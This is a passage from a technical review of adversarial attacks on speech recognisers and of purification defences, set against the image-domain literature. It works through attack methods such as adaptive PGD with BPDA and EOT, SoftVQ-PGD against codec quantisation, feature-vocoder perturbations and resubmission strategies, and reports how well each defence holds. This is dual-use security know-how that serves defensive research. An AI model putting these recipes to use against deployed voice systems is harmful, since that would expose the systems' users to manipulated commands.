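| Diffusion on the spectrogram | 99% | 92% | 72% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 89% | 84% |

Wu and colleagues rebuilt Joshi and colleagues' defence for this comparison and found the same pattern. The denoiser trained on stored attacks was useless against an adaptive attack, and fine-tuning it through a frozen classifier helped considerably. AudioPure, which was not trained on attacks, did twice as well as the fine-tuned denoiser. However, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the TasNet denoiser for only 1,000 steps, and accuracy on clean recordings fell by eight points, so a better-trained version might have come closer to AudioPure.

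The choice between waveform and spectrogram mattered even more when the limit on the attack applied to its total energy (the L2 norm) instead of to each sample. After 100 steps, AudioPure still got 84% right, while the spectrogram version got only 49%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the spectrogram has already lost information that the denoiser needs. WavePurifier, which gave some of the best transcripts under fixed attacks, also works on spectrograms.

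To make the attack strong, they tried more steps and averaged gradients over more random runs. AudioPure's accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps, and the extra averaging made hardly any difference. Under FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries, AudioPure still classified 86% of the digits correctly. The white-box attack brought accuracy only two points lower with 100 steps, and was weaker than FAKEBOB with ten. The adversarially trained classifier scored 92% under the black-box attack and 71% under the white-box one. AudioPure may simply be hard to attack, but access to gradients helped the attacker so little that it is worth looking for a better attack.

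Wu and colleagues obtained a mathematical guarantee of robustness with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a recording and takes the most common answer. For 40% of the recordings, it proves with high statistical confidence that no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.25 can cause a misclassification. The measured accuracy against PGD at almost the same limit was 84%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the guarantee requires far more noise and a single denoising step. Unlike the guaranteed 40%, the 84% could fall if someone finds a better attack.

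The best amount of noise for AudioPure to add also depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender does not know. When the attack's changes to the audio were limited to 0.002, accuracy under a ten-step attack was 94% with one diffusion step of noise and 67% with ten. At eight times that limit, accuracy was 0% with one diffusion step and highest, at 69%, with five.

Single spoken digits are an easy case for this kind of defence. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffWave on another dataset, which has only four keywords but recordings of different lengths, and accuracy under the same ten-step attack was still only 61%. For whole sentences, Kühne and colleagues found that two steps of DiffWave more than doubled the character errors on clean speech. No published study appears to have tested AudioPure against adaptive attacks on a recogniser that transcribes sentences.

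Research on other voice systems shows why such tests are rare. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* describes a BPDA and EOT attack in which every random sample requires a full run of the denoiser. The paper leaves out WavePurifier because it needs three diffusion passes each time. *De-AntiFake* (2025) studies the reverse situation, in which people add perturbations to their recordings to prevent voice cloning and the cloner uses a diffusion model to remove them. Protection that survives this cleaning remained difficult to achieve, whether the protectors used BPDA or more exact gradients. That agrees with Wu and colleagues' result, although vanishing and exploding gradients could explain part of both.

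### When the adaptive attack is too weak

A neural audio codec compresses sound with an autoencoder. The encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, which the codec replaces with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the error that remains, and so on. A codec with few codebooks loses fine detail, including much of the adversarial perturbation, but adding more codebooks preserves the perturbation along with the rest of the detail.

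Prescott and colleagues placed three such codecs in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. Against fixed PGD at a limit of 0.001, all three did better than conventional compression:

| Defence | Whisper, WER | wav2vec 2.0, WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 5.2% |

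The WER often followed a U-shaped curve as the number of codebooks varied. It was high when the codec removed too much of the speech and rose again when more of the perturbation got through, so an intermediate setting appeared to be best.

The first adaptive attack, which used BPDA and EOT, was too weak to show whether the codecs work. At a limit of 0.005, Whisper alone had a WER of 77%, while the three codecs kept it at about 7%. With the codecs, the WER had been higher under the fixed attack, at 9% to 11%, even though that attack's limit was five times smaller. An attacker can always reuse a smaller perturbation that works, so the adaptive search must have missed effective perturbations. Prescott and colleagues found that the attack's loss had hardly improved during the search.

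The identity is a poor approximation here because the codec rounds each code to the nearest codebook entry. Suppose a code has the value 0.40 and the nearest entries are 0 and 1. The codec outputs 0, even if the attacker raises the code to 0.45, but above 0.5 the output jumps to 1. The identity would predict a small change in the output for every small change in the code, whereas the actual output either stays the same or jumps.

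Prescott and colleagues' better attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries e_j during the search:

$$\tilde Q(r)=\sum_j w_j e_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau)}$$

In the example, with τ = 0.1, raising the code r from 0.40 to 0.45 raises the average from 0.12 to 0.27. The attacker can now tell from the gradient that the boundary is near and in which direction it lies. Prescott and colleagues lowered τ from about 1 to 0.1 during the attack, so that the average gradually approached real rounding. They then tested the finished perturbations on the unmodified codec.

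SoftVQ-PGD generally caused the most damage of the three attacks, and the difference was large at low and intermediate numbers of codebooks. The apparent best setting largely disappeared, and in many cases the WER now levelled off or fell as the number of codebooks grew, though DAC with Whisper was an exception. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate the error rates. Prescott and colleagues used the same schedule for τ throughout, so an attacker who tuned it for each codec could probably do more damage.

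An earlier experiment on protecting conversations from eavesdroppers suggests that PGD itself can also be the weak part of a test. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) trained a network to take two seconds of speech and produce half a second of sound to disrupt DeepSpeech half a second later. The sound's peak was 0.8% of the speech's peak. To defeat a public denoiser, they retrained the network with gradients through the denoiser and DeepSpeech together.

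| Added sound | WER, no denoiser | WER, denoiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Random noise, 10% of the speech's peak | 47.1% | 12.2% |
| PGD with access to the whole recording | 100.9% | 28.0% |
| Voice camouflage | 80.2% | 47.0% |

The denoiser completely removed the effect of the random noise, even though that noise was more than twelve times as strong as the camouflage. Without a denoiser, PGD was more effective than the camouflage, as expected, since it does not have to predict what comes next. With the denoiser, the camouflage was more effective. PGD had evidently not found the worst perturbation after 30 steps, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Testing the denoiser with PGD alone would therefore have given a WER of 28%, when it could reach at least 47%.

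### Attacks on the denoiser itself

A denoiser in front of a recogniser is another network for an attacker to exploit. Makarov and colleagues tried to make speech denoisers output a different sentence. For each of 100 pairs, they took a noisy recording of one sentence and searched for a perturbation that would make the denoiser's output match a clean recording of another. The attack needed no gradients from a recogniser. Five versions of Whisper then transcribed the output:

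| Denoiser | Limit on the attack | SNR of the perturbation | Target WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts clean speech directly | None | −2.9 dB | 2% |
| Predicts clean speech directly | Moderate | 12.9 dB | 20% |
| Predicts clean speech directly | Tight | 32.5 dB | 117% |
| Predicts a mask | Moderate | 12.9 dB | 23% |
| Diffusion | None | −11.0 dB | 47% |
| Diffusion | Moderate | 7.9 dB | 80% |

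At an SNR of 12.9 dB, the perturbation is large, with almost a quarter of the recording's amplitude, though the attack shaped it so that louder sounds would mask it. The attack failed under the tightest limit. When it succeeds, the denoiser outputs clear speech with the wrong words, so the choice of recogniser hardly matters. An attacker could therefore target a private recogniser that takes its input from a public denoiser.

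The diffusion model resisted the attack better, which Makarov and colleagues attribute partly to its random sampling. With no limit on the attack, freezing the random noise cut the target WER from 47% to 27%. They do not report averaging gradients over several random runs at each step (EOT), which might have achieved some of the same reduction without freezing the noise. Randomness does not explain all of the resistance, because even with the noise frozen, the attack needed a louder perturbation than it did against the direct denoiser and reproduced the sentence less well. Using 35 diffusion steps instead of 15 also raised the target WER from 22% to 57%.

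Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, aimed only to make the output unintelligible, which is easier, but limited audibility much more strictly. They kept the perturbation 12 dB below the estimated masking threshold and used about an hour of computing per recording. The attack made four public denoisers, including a version of the Demucs model that Sreeram and colleagues adapted as a defence, turn understandable speech into gibberish, even when the recording had almost no background noise.

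In a listening test on three of the denoisers, fifteen audio researchers identified the attacked recording in 59% of comparisons, which was not significantly better than guessing. They could transcribe the attacked recordings reasonably well before denoising but got almost none of the words right afterwards, so a recogniser would have done better on these recordings without the denoiser.

The fourth denoiser, Full-SubNet+, resisted attack longer because its gradients exploded, sometimes reaching 10³⁰. Schwarzer and colleagues expect a better attack to overcome this. Their attempts to make a denoiser output a chosen sentence scored well on automatic measures, but the sentence was barely audible. Makarov and colleagues got better results, probably because they allowed louder perturbations.

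Schwarzer and colleagues found that most of these perturbations transferred poorly to other denoisers, and suggest choosing a denoiser at random for each recording. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) similarly reports that, in systems that identify speakers, adaptive attacks on one of its denoisers lost their effect once that denoiser was removed. An attacker who knew the set of possible denoisers could average gradients over all of them, but a single perturbation would then have to work against every denoiser.

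### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

All the defences so far assume that the attacker adds a limited signal to the waveform. The feature-vocoder attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* has no such limit. If E is the pretrained network that computes the speech features and V is the vocoder, the attacked recording is

$$x'=V\big(E(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \|\delta\|\le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|$$

AudioShield uses the same construction, but with one fixed δ for all recordings. Here the attacker searches for a new δ for each recording, using gradients from an undefended Whisper small, and also penalises jitter and unusual high frequencies. This is a fixed attack, yet it did far better than the others against both defences on LibriSpeech:

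| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training of Whisper | AudioPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.17% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.38% |
| VMI-FGSM, a PGD variant that transfers better | 78.84% | 30.29% | 42.38% |
| Muting prefix | 99.52% | 6.11% | 6.80% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 70.86% |

AudioPure nearly eliminated the damage from PGD but did almost nothing against the new attack. On clean English speech it raised the WER by only 1.4 points, much less than in Kühne and colleagues' experiment with DeepSpeech. (The figures for Chinese are less trustworthy, because the character error rate is given as 28% for clean speech after AudioPure but 6% for speech with the muting prefix, and one of these is presumably wrong.) VMI-FGSM also largely got through AudioPure with an ordinary waveform perturbation, so the good result against PGD doesn't extend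 to every fixed attack within the same limit.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what is held equal, because the feature-vocoder attack rebuilds every sample of the recording, with no limit on how much each can change. AudioPure's noise is meant to drown out a small added signal, which this attack does not produce. To make the attacks comparable, the researchers discarded all settings that scored below 2.5 on any of three automatic measures of speech quality, then chose each attack's most damaging remaining setting on the undefended model. For PGD, that was a limit of 0.02, which is easy to hear. PGD scored lower than the feature-vocoder attack on all three measures, so greater audible damage does not explain the feature-vocoder attack's success.

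However, these measures score how good a recording sounds without comparing it with the original, so a vocoder could score well by producing clean speech in a slightly different voice or with altered sounds. The listening test partly fills this gap. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the attacked recordings indistinguishable from the originals and noticed distortion in 8% of those they heard alone. Their transcripts had a WER of 5.5%, so the words were still intelligible. The volunteers did not rate the PGD recordings, so the attacks can be compared only on the automatic measures.

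When the researchers removed the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser, Whisper's WER was only 6.6%, so almost all the errors come from the deliberate changes to the features rather than from the vocoder. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to find recordings that people understand and recognisers do not. It is weak evidence of how well AudioPure removes small waveform perturbations, and no evidence of how well it removes adaptive ones, since none of the attacks used its gradients.

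Adversarial training did no better than AudioPure against the new feature-vocoder attack. The best defence in Joshi and colleagues' experiment, a denoiser, may share this weakness because it too was trained only on limited changes to the waveform. No one appears to have tested it against this attack.

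## Do findings from images hold for speech?

Researchers have been attacking image denoisers since 2014, longer and more thoroughly than speech denoisers. If sound behaves like images in the relevant ways, the results give some idea of how speech defences would fare against attacks not yet tried on them.

### Autoencoders in front of image classifiers

One of the oldest experiments is also among the closest to what a DAAE would do. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits until each got more than 99% of the images wrong. They then put a denoising autoencoder, trained on random noise rather than attacks, in front of the classifiers. The error rate on the attacked images fell to between 5% and 12%. An autoencoder trained on attacked images reduced it to between 2% and 9%, even when the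 attacks came from a different classifier.

This was a fixed attack. When Gu and Rigazio computed new attacks on the autoencoder and classifier together, much smaller changes to the image were enough:

| Classifier | Mean distortion, classifier alone | Mean distortion, with autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network with 100 units per layer | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Network with 200 units per layer | 0.087 | 0.051 |
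| Classifier built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 |

These figures are for the autoencoder trained on attacks. Gu and Rigazio report the same weakness, without figures, for the one trained on random noise. An attacker who knew about the denoiser was therefore better off with it in place. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder has blind spots of its own because it is trained without regard to the classification task. A DAAE is also trained this way.

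In *MagNet* (2017), Meng and Chen used one autoencoder to detect and reject images that it reconstructed badly, and another, the reformer, to move the remaining images towards normal ones before classification. They claimed protection only against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the autoencoders, and chose among several autoencoders at random. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for perturbations that got past all of them. These perturbations also got past the defender's 16 autoencoders, which the attack had never used, in 99% of attempts on handwritten digits and 100% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The distortion had to rise by only 37% for the digits and 50% for CIFAR-10.

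In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, whose denoiser is trained with a discriminator. They only had to include the denoiser in the gradient calculation, and every attack succeeded. On digits, the attacks needed 6% more distortion than without the defence. Even an ideal denoiser can enlarge some perturbations, and this one increased the mean distance between the attacked images and the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. The result casts doubt on the idea that a discriminator brings robustness, although APE-GAN's discriminator classifies images and a DAAE's classifies codes.

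Taking the classifier into account when training the denoiser did not prevent these failures, because the training still included no search for perturbations that defeat the whole system. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, noticed that a classifier can amplify a small leftover perturbation layer by layer, so they trained their denoiser to minimise the difference between the classifier's outputs for the clean and the denoised image. It won a competition for defences at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Changing each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 levels cut accuracy to 0%, and the attack could produce any wrong label it aimed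 for.

There is less evidence on the other two generative defences. *Defense-GAN* (2018) replaces each image with the closest one that a GAN can generate, a method that the Montréal group adapted for speech. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, who proposed it, found it consistently effective against several attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in their work on obfuscated gradients, broke it only partly, with a success rate of 45% on handwritten digits. *PuVAE* (2019) uses a variational autoencoder and the class labels of the training images. This design is hard to carry over to speech because transcripts do not come from a short list of classes.

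### Diffusion purifiers and their shrinking scores

Diffusion models revived the idea. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, as AudioPure later did with sound. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. They do not prove that any particular image returns to its original. In their tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure beat adversarial training by up to 5.4 percentage points, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists its reported accuracy under attack as 70.64%.

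Nie and colleagues had computed their gradients with the adjoint method, the memory-saving technique that Wu and colleagues later used on AudioPure. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that the method is exact in theory but depends in practice on an approximate numerical solver. Their alternative removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so that the whole calculation fits in memory and ordinary backpropagation works. With PGD and averaging over random runs, DiffPure's accuracy was 74% with adjoint gradients and 47% with theirs. Other purifiers lost even more when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA, which skips the denoiser's gradient, with gradients through the defence:

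| Defence | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with gradients through the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 81% | 47% |
| GDMP (diffusion) | 76% | 24% |
| ADP (similar to diffusion) | 67% | 33% |
| DISCO (not diffusion) | 47% | 0% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the weakness of BPDA to its treating the purifier as the identity function. This approximation works for blurring and JPEG compression, but a diffusion model alters even clean images considerably. The paper also finds that purifiers seldom restore the original image and instead mostly smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction.

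AudioPure, the best speech defence in an adaptive test, reached 84% accuracy on spoken digits. That test also used adjoint gradients, so the figure may be too high for the same reason as DiffPure's. The error could be smaller for AudioPure because it takes only a few diffusion steps. With so few steps, it should be feasible to backpropagate directly through the denoiser, which would show whether the figure is too high.

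Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that an attack on a purified classifier works mainly by steering the diffusion model so that its output already belongs to the wrong class. They also object to tests that purify each attacked image only once. Purification uses fresh random noise each time, so if it defeats a perturbation 80% of the time, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. They report that the protection from diffusion collapses once tests allow for resubmission. Resubmission is also possible with speech, since an attacker can play the same recording to a smart speaker repeatedly.

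Their strongest attack adds smooth, low-frequency changes that resemble natural variation in images, the kind of change that a denoiser tends to keep as content. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, tried it on a version of DiffPure, whose accuracy fell to 0.0%. Their own purifier kept 90% on 64 images. It repeatedly moves the image towards a target built from two denoised versions,

$$x_{\text{target}}=u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

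where u_c comes from denoising with heavy noise, which erases more of the perturbation, and u_f from denoising with light noise, which keeps more detail. The version that scored 90% also uses a model of what perturbations look like, trained on attacks.

There is reason to be cautious about that figure, because the main tests of TARO use 20 steps of PGD and approximate gradients, whereas Lee and Kim used 200 steps. Without the perturbation model, TARO scored 88% in the main test but 71% under AutoAttack with gradients through the full process. With the model, it scored about 87% in both. However, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies which found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, and instead tests with 200 steps of PGD averaged over 20 random runs.

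Such tests take a lot of computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack with approximate gradients left a diffusion purifier with 69% accuracy. A stronger attack reduced average accuracy to 28% on 64 images that the system had classified correctly, but it took two days on two data-centre graphics cards. So, as of 2026, the standard diffusion method for purifying images has failed, and newer methods have high reported scores but few outsiders have had time to attack them.

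### An image-style autoencoder on speech

Soon after the first targeted attacks on DeepSpeech, Yang, Li, Chen and Song (2018) tested four image defences on audio in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*: rounding the samples, smoothing the waveform, halving the sampling rate, and passing the audio through an autoencoder modelled on MagNet. The autoencoder compressed the spectrogram frame by frame and rebuilt it.

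This defence did worst of the four. On unattacked recordings, it raised DeepSpeech's WER from 27.5% to 57.6% on Common Voice and from 12.4% to 30.0% on LibriSpeech. Attacked recordings still had WERs of 76.5% and 99.4% after cleaning. On single commands, it cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 8.2%, but a classifier guessing at random among the ten possible commands would output the attacker's choice 10% of the time. On images, by contrast, MagNet had at least stopped fixed attacks.

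This result is discouraging for the DAAE but not decisive. Yang and colleagues do not mention using corruption or a discriminator to train their autoencoder. It also doubled the WER on clean speech, and a better autoencoder might have preserved the words.

The simpler transformations recovered much of the speech from fixed attacks, so Yang and colleagues attacked those adaptively. These are the results for 50 LibriSpeech recordings, with loudness on Carlini and Wagner's peak scale:

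| Transformation | Success of the adaptive attack | Loudness of the perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (fixed attack) | – | −36 dB |
| Halving the sampling rate | 92% | −21 dB |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 98% | −11 dB |
| Median smoothing | 98% | −24 dB |

Yang and colleagues describe the extra distortion from rounding as small enough for people to ignore. That is hard to accept, since an increase of 25 dB is about 18 times the amplitude. Although the transformations failed to stop the attack, they made its distortion much louder.

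### Checking whether the transcript is consistent

Their proposed detector uses a property of speech that photographs lack. The first half of a recording should have the same transcript whether it is processed alone or with the rest, so the detector flags a recording when the two versions differ too much. For an ordinary sentence, DeepSpeech transcribed the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps" and the same part of the full recording as "then good bye said the rats". For an attacked recording, it transcribed the whole as "this is an adversarial example" but the first half alone as "thes on adequate".

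On DeepSpeech, the detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.93, meaning that it rated a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one about 93% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Yang and colleagues then tried to defeat the detector. Perturbing only the first half worked on 2% of recordings. An attack that optimised the first half and the whole sentence together lowered the AUC to 0.61, but only when the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording. When the cut was random, the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.89, which they took as evidence of robustness.

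Tramèr and colleagues fooled the random version. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack included different cut points in its loss and succeeded every time with little extra perturbation. Yang and colleagues had tried much the same thing with up to three cut points, so their test was probably a weak version of the attack that succeeded. The detector also needs enough speech to divide, and in a 2026 comparison it failed completely on recordings of one or two words.

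### Rebuilding speech from what people hear

Hussain and colleagues' detector, WaveGuard, compares the transcript of a recording with the transcript of a transformed copy, as Kühne and colleagues later did with a diffusion model. Two of its five transformations are specific to sound. One converts the recording to a mel spectrogram, which discards the phase, and then estimates a new phase to turn the spectrogram back into a waveform. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), models the vocal tract as a filter. It expresses each sample as a weighted sum of the previous p samples plus a source signal e:

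$$x_n=\sum_{k=1}^{p}a_k\,x_{n-k}+e_n$$

WaveGuard keeps the weights and replaces the source signal with random noise, so the copy should preserve the speech sounds but lose most of the exact waveform.

On 100 Common Voice recordings, all five transformations detected at least 95% of fixed targeted attacks. Detection accuracy was between 83% and 92% against the universal perturbation, which only garbles the transcript. The transformations often restored the original words too. After four of the five, one recording altered by Qin and colleagues' quiet attack was transcribed correctly as "this is no place for you". The version of their attack designed for playback in rooms was harder to undo. After rounding, one transcript read "hey de laggle", when the attacker's target was "hey google".

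An adaptive attacker has to make both transcripts match the target sentence t:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2^2+c_1L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+c_2L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),t\big)\qquad\text{while}\qquad\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

Hussain and colleagues report that this attack defeated rounding, resampling and filtering more easily, but had to add clearly audible noise against the mel and LPC transformations. They contrast this with images, where adaptive attacks have broken most defences that transform the input. The contrast is plausible, because a perturbation must change the speech sounds to survive in the LPC weights. But Hussain and colleagues were testing their own defence, and Yang and colleagues' experience with their own detector is a reason for caution. The random source signal in LPC also makes a gradient from a single run unreliable.

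### Voting on words and varying the rounding

Randomised smoothing, which gave Wu and colleagues their guarantee for spoken digits, takes a vote over many noisy copies. Whole transcripts seldom match exactly, so voting on sentences fails. For example, three noisy copies of the kitchen request might come out as "please turn off the chicken light", "please turn of the kitchen light" and "these turn off the kitchen light". All three transcripts differ, but each correct word appears in at least two of them. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* therefore uses ROVER, a 1997 program that aligns transcripts by the timing of their words and picks the most common word at each position. NIST, the US standards institute, developed ROVER to combine different recognisers. Olivier and Raj, who adapted it, also clean the noisy copies with a speech enhancer. They attacked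 the system adaptively and found that only very loud perturbations broke it. This result is experimental, and a better attack could overturn it, because the mathematical guarantee for digits does not cover ROVER's alignment step. Voting over many copies is also slow.

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the recording unchanged and randomly picks the number format the network uses to process it. The three options are a 32-bit format (FP32) and two 16-bit formats. FP16 covers a narrower range of values than FP32, while BF16 keeps the range but rounds more coarsely. Switching formats has little effect on accuracy for ordinary speech. Whisper's WER was 2.03% with each format, though one encoder-decoder model's WER rose from 2.9% to 3.8% with random selection.

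The effect on attacks is surprisingly large. Pizarro and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against FP32 versions of four recognisers, then changed only the format:

| Recogniser | Exact target, FP32 | Exact target, FP16 | Exact target, BF16 | Exact target, random format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 100% | 72% | 17% | 61% |
| Encoder-decoder with recurrent layers | 100% | 52% | 23% | 59% |
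| Transformer | 100% | 65% | 43% | 69% |
| Whisper | 100% | 28% | 39% | 56% |

The last column is the one that matters to a defender, and there the attacker still succeeds more than half the time. One draw in three uses the attacker's own format, so if each play draws a new format, an attacker who plays the recording five times has an 87% chance of matching it at least once. Pizarro and colleagues also measure errors only against the attacker's sentence, so their figures do not measure how often the system recovered the speaker's words.

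Their adaptive attack optimises the perturbation for all three formats together. Every attack then succeeded, and the perturbation became only 1 to 2.4 dB louder in tests on three CTC models. Disagreement between formats can also be used to detect attacks, but under the adaptive attack this detector's AUC fell to 0.48, no better than chance. Adding a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty in each format forced the attacker to make the perturbation nearly as loud as the speech, or slightly louder. The combined detector still performed at chance level, so the added measure only helps if a person is there to hear the noise.

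### What makes sound different

Speech inputs can be larger or smaller than image inputs. Three seconds of speech is 48,000 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072 and the input to a standard classifier for larger photographs is about 150,000. Variable length is a more important difference than size, and it mostly favours the attacker. Engineers can resize a photograph to suit the purifier, but squeezing a long sentence into a fixed frame blurs its sounds together. Long recordings caused problems for both the Montréal group's GANs and DiffWave, and they made Carlini and Wagner's attack easier. The sound that mutes Whisper is an exception, because the attack fails mostly on long recordings.

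Purification is harder for speech recognition because a recogniser outputs a sequence of words. An image purifier succeeds if the result falls anywhere within the right class, but a transcript is correct only if every word is. If each word independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a ten-word sentence will be fully correct about 60% of the time. Image results hint at a similar problem. With the same type of classifier, Wesego and Rooshenas' best purifier in one test lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points when there were ten classes and by 6.8 points when there were a hundred. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, rounding returned 64% of attacked single commands to the right label with almost no loss of accuracy on clean ones, and they too suspected that full transcription would be harder to defend.

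A targeted attacker may need to get every word of a command right, since one wrong word can spoil it. An attacker who only wants errors has an easier task, because each word is another chance to cause one. Yang and colleagues used language context to build a consistency check that has no counterpart for a single image label, but context can also spread an early error through the rest of a transcript.

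The evidence is divided on whether computing features from the waveform helps the defender. The defender can discard information at this step. WaveGuard's mel transformation relies on this, and its adaptive test is the best evidence that phase can be useful to a defender. WavePurifier and the Montréal GANs lose this advantage because they reuse the phase of the attacked audio. Attackers can also exploit discarded information, as hidden voice commands show, and under Wu and colleagues' stronger adaptive attacks, purification worked better on the waveform than on the spectrogram.

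Qin and colleagues' listening tests showed that auditory masking helps an attack go unnoticed. It is less certain whether masking also makes the perturbation fragile. In WaveGuard's tests, Qin and colleagues' quiet attack was the easiest to undo, but it ran on Lingvo while Carlini and Wagner's ran on DeepSpeech, so the recogniser may explain the difference. Pizarro and colleagues compared attacks with and without masking on the same recognisers. Against the FP32 version of Whisper with random formats, the attack with masking succeeded 77% of the time and the one without it 56%.

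Targeted attacks transfer poorly on speech, which is the most useful difference from images for a defender. Carlini and Wagner made image perturbations against their own autoencoders that also worked on MagNet's, which had entirely different parameters. Pizarro and colleagues' speech perturbations often failed on the same network with different rounding. Part of this gap arises because Carlini and Wagner optimised over 32 autoencoders to make their attack transfer. Optimising the speech attack over three number formats was enough to stop the rounding failures. But untargeted attacks transfer well between related recognisers, as Nafez and colleagues found with fine-tuned models.

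### What carried over

Speech defenses need adaptive tests as much as image defenses do. Joshi and colleagues' first speech denoiser failed in the same way as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, and adaptive attacks defeated the consistency detector, as they had MagNet. One adaptive test is also not enough, since DiffPure held up against its inventors' attack but lost much of its accuracy under a better one. Most adaptive attacks on AudioPure and WaveGuard so far have come from the people who proposed those defenses.

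Denoising defences also reduced accuracy on clean inputs, and the loss was larger for speech than for images. DiffPure lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 91.4%. DiffWave and the MagNet-style autoencoder harmed recognition of clean speech far more, although DEMUCS, a speech denoiser, avoided most of this loss on some recognisers.

Autoencoders succeeded against fixed attacks on images, but not in the one direct test on speech. Targeted attacks also transfer less easily between speech models than between image models, so a secret or randomly chosen defence is more of an obstacle for speech. Defences that rebuild speech from a model of hearing or of the vocal tract have no close equivalent among the image defences that have been broken, so we can infer little from the image results about whether they will last.
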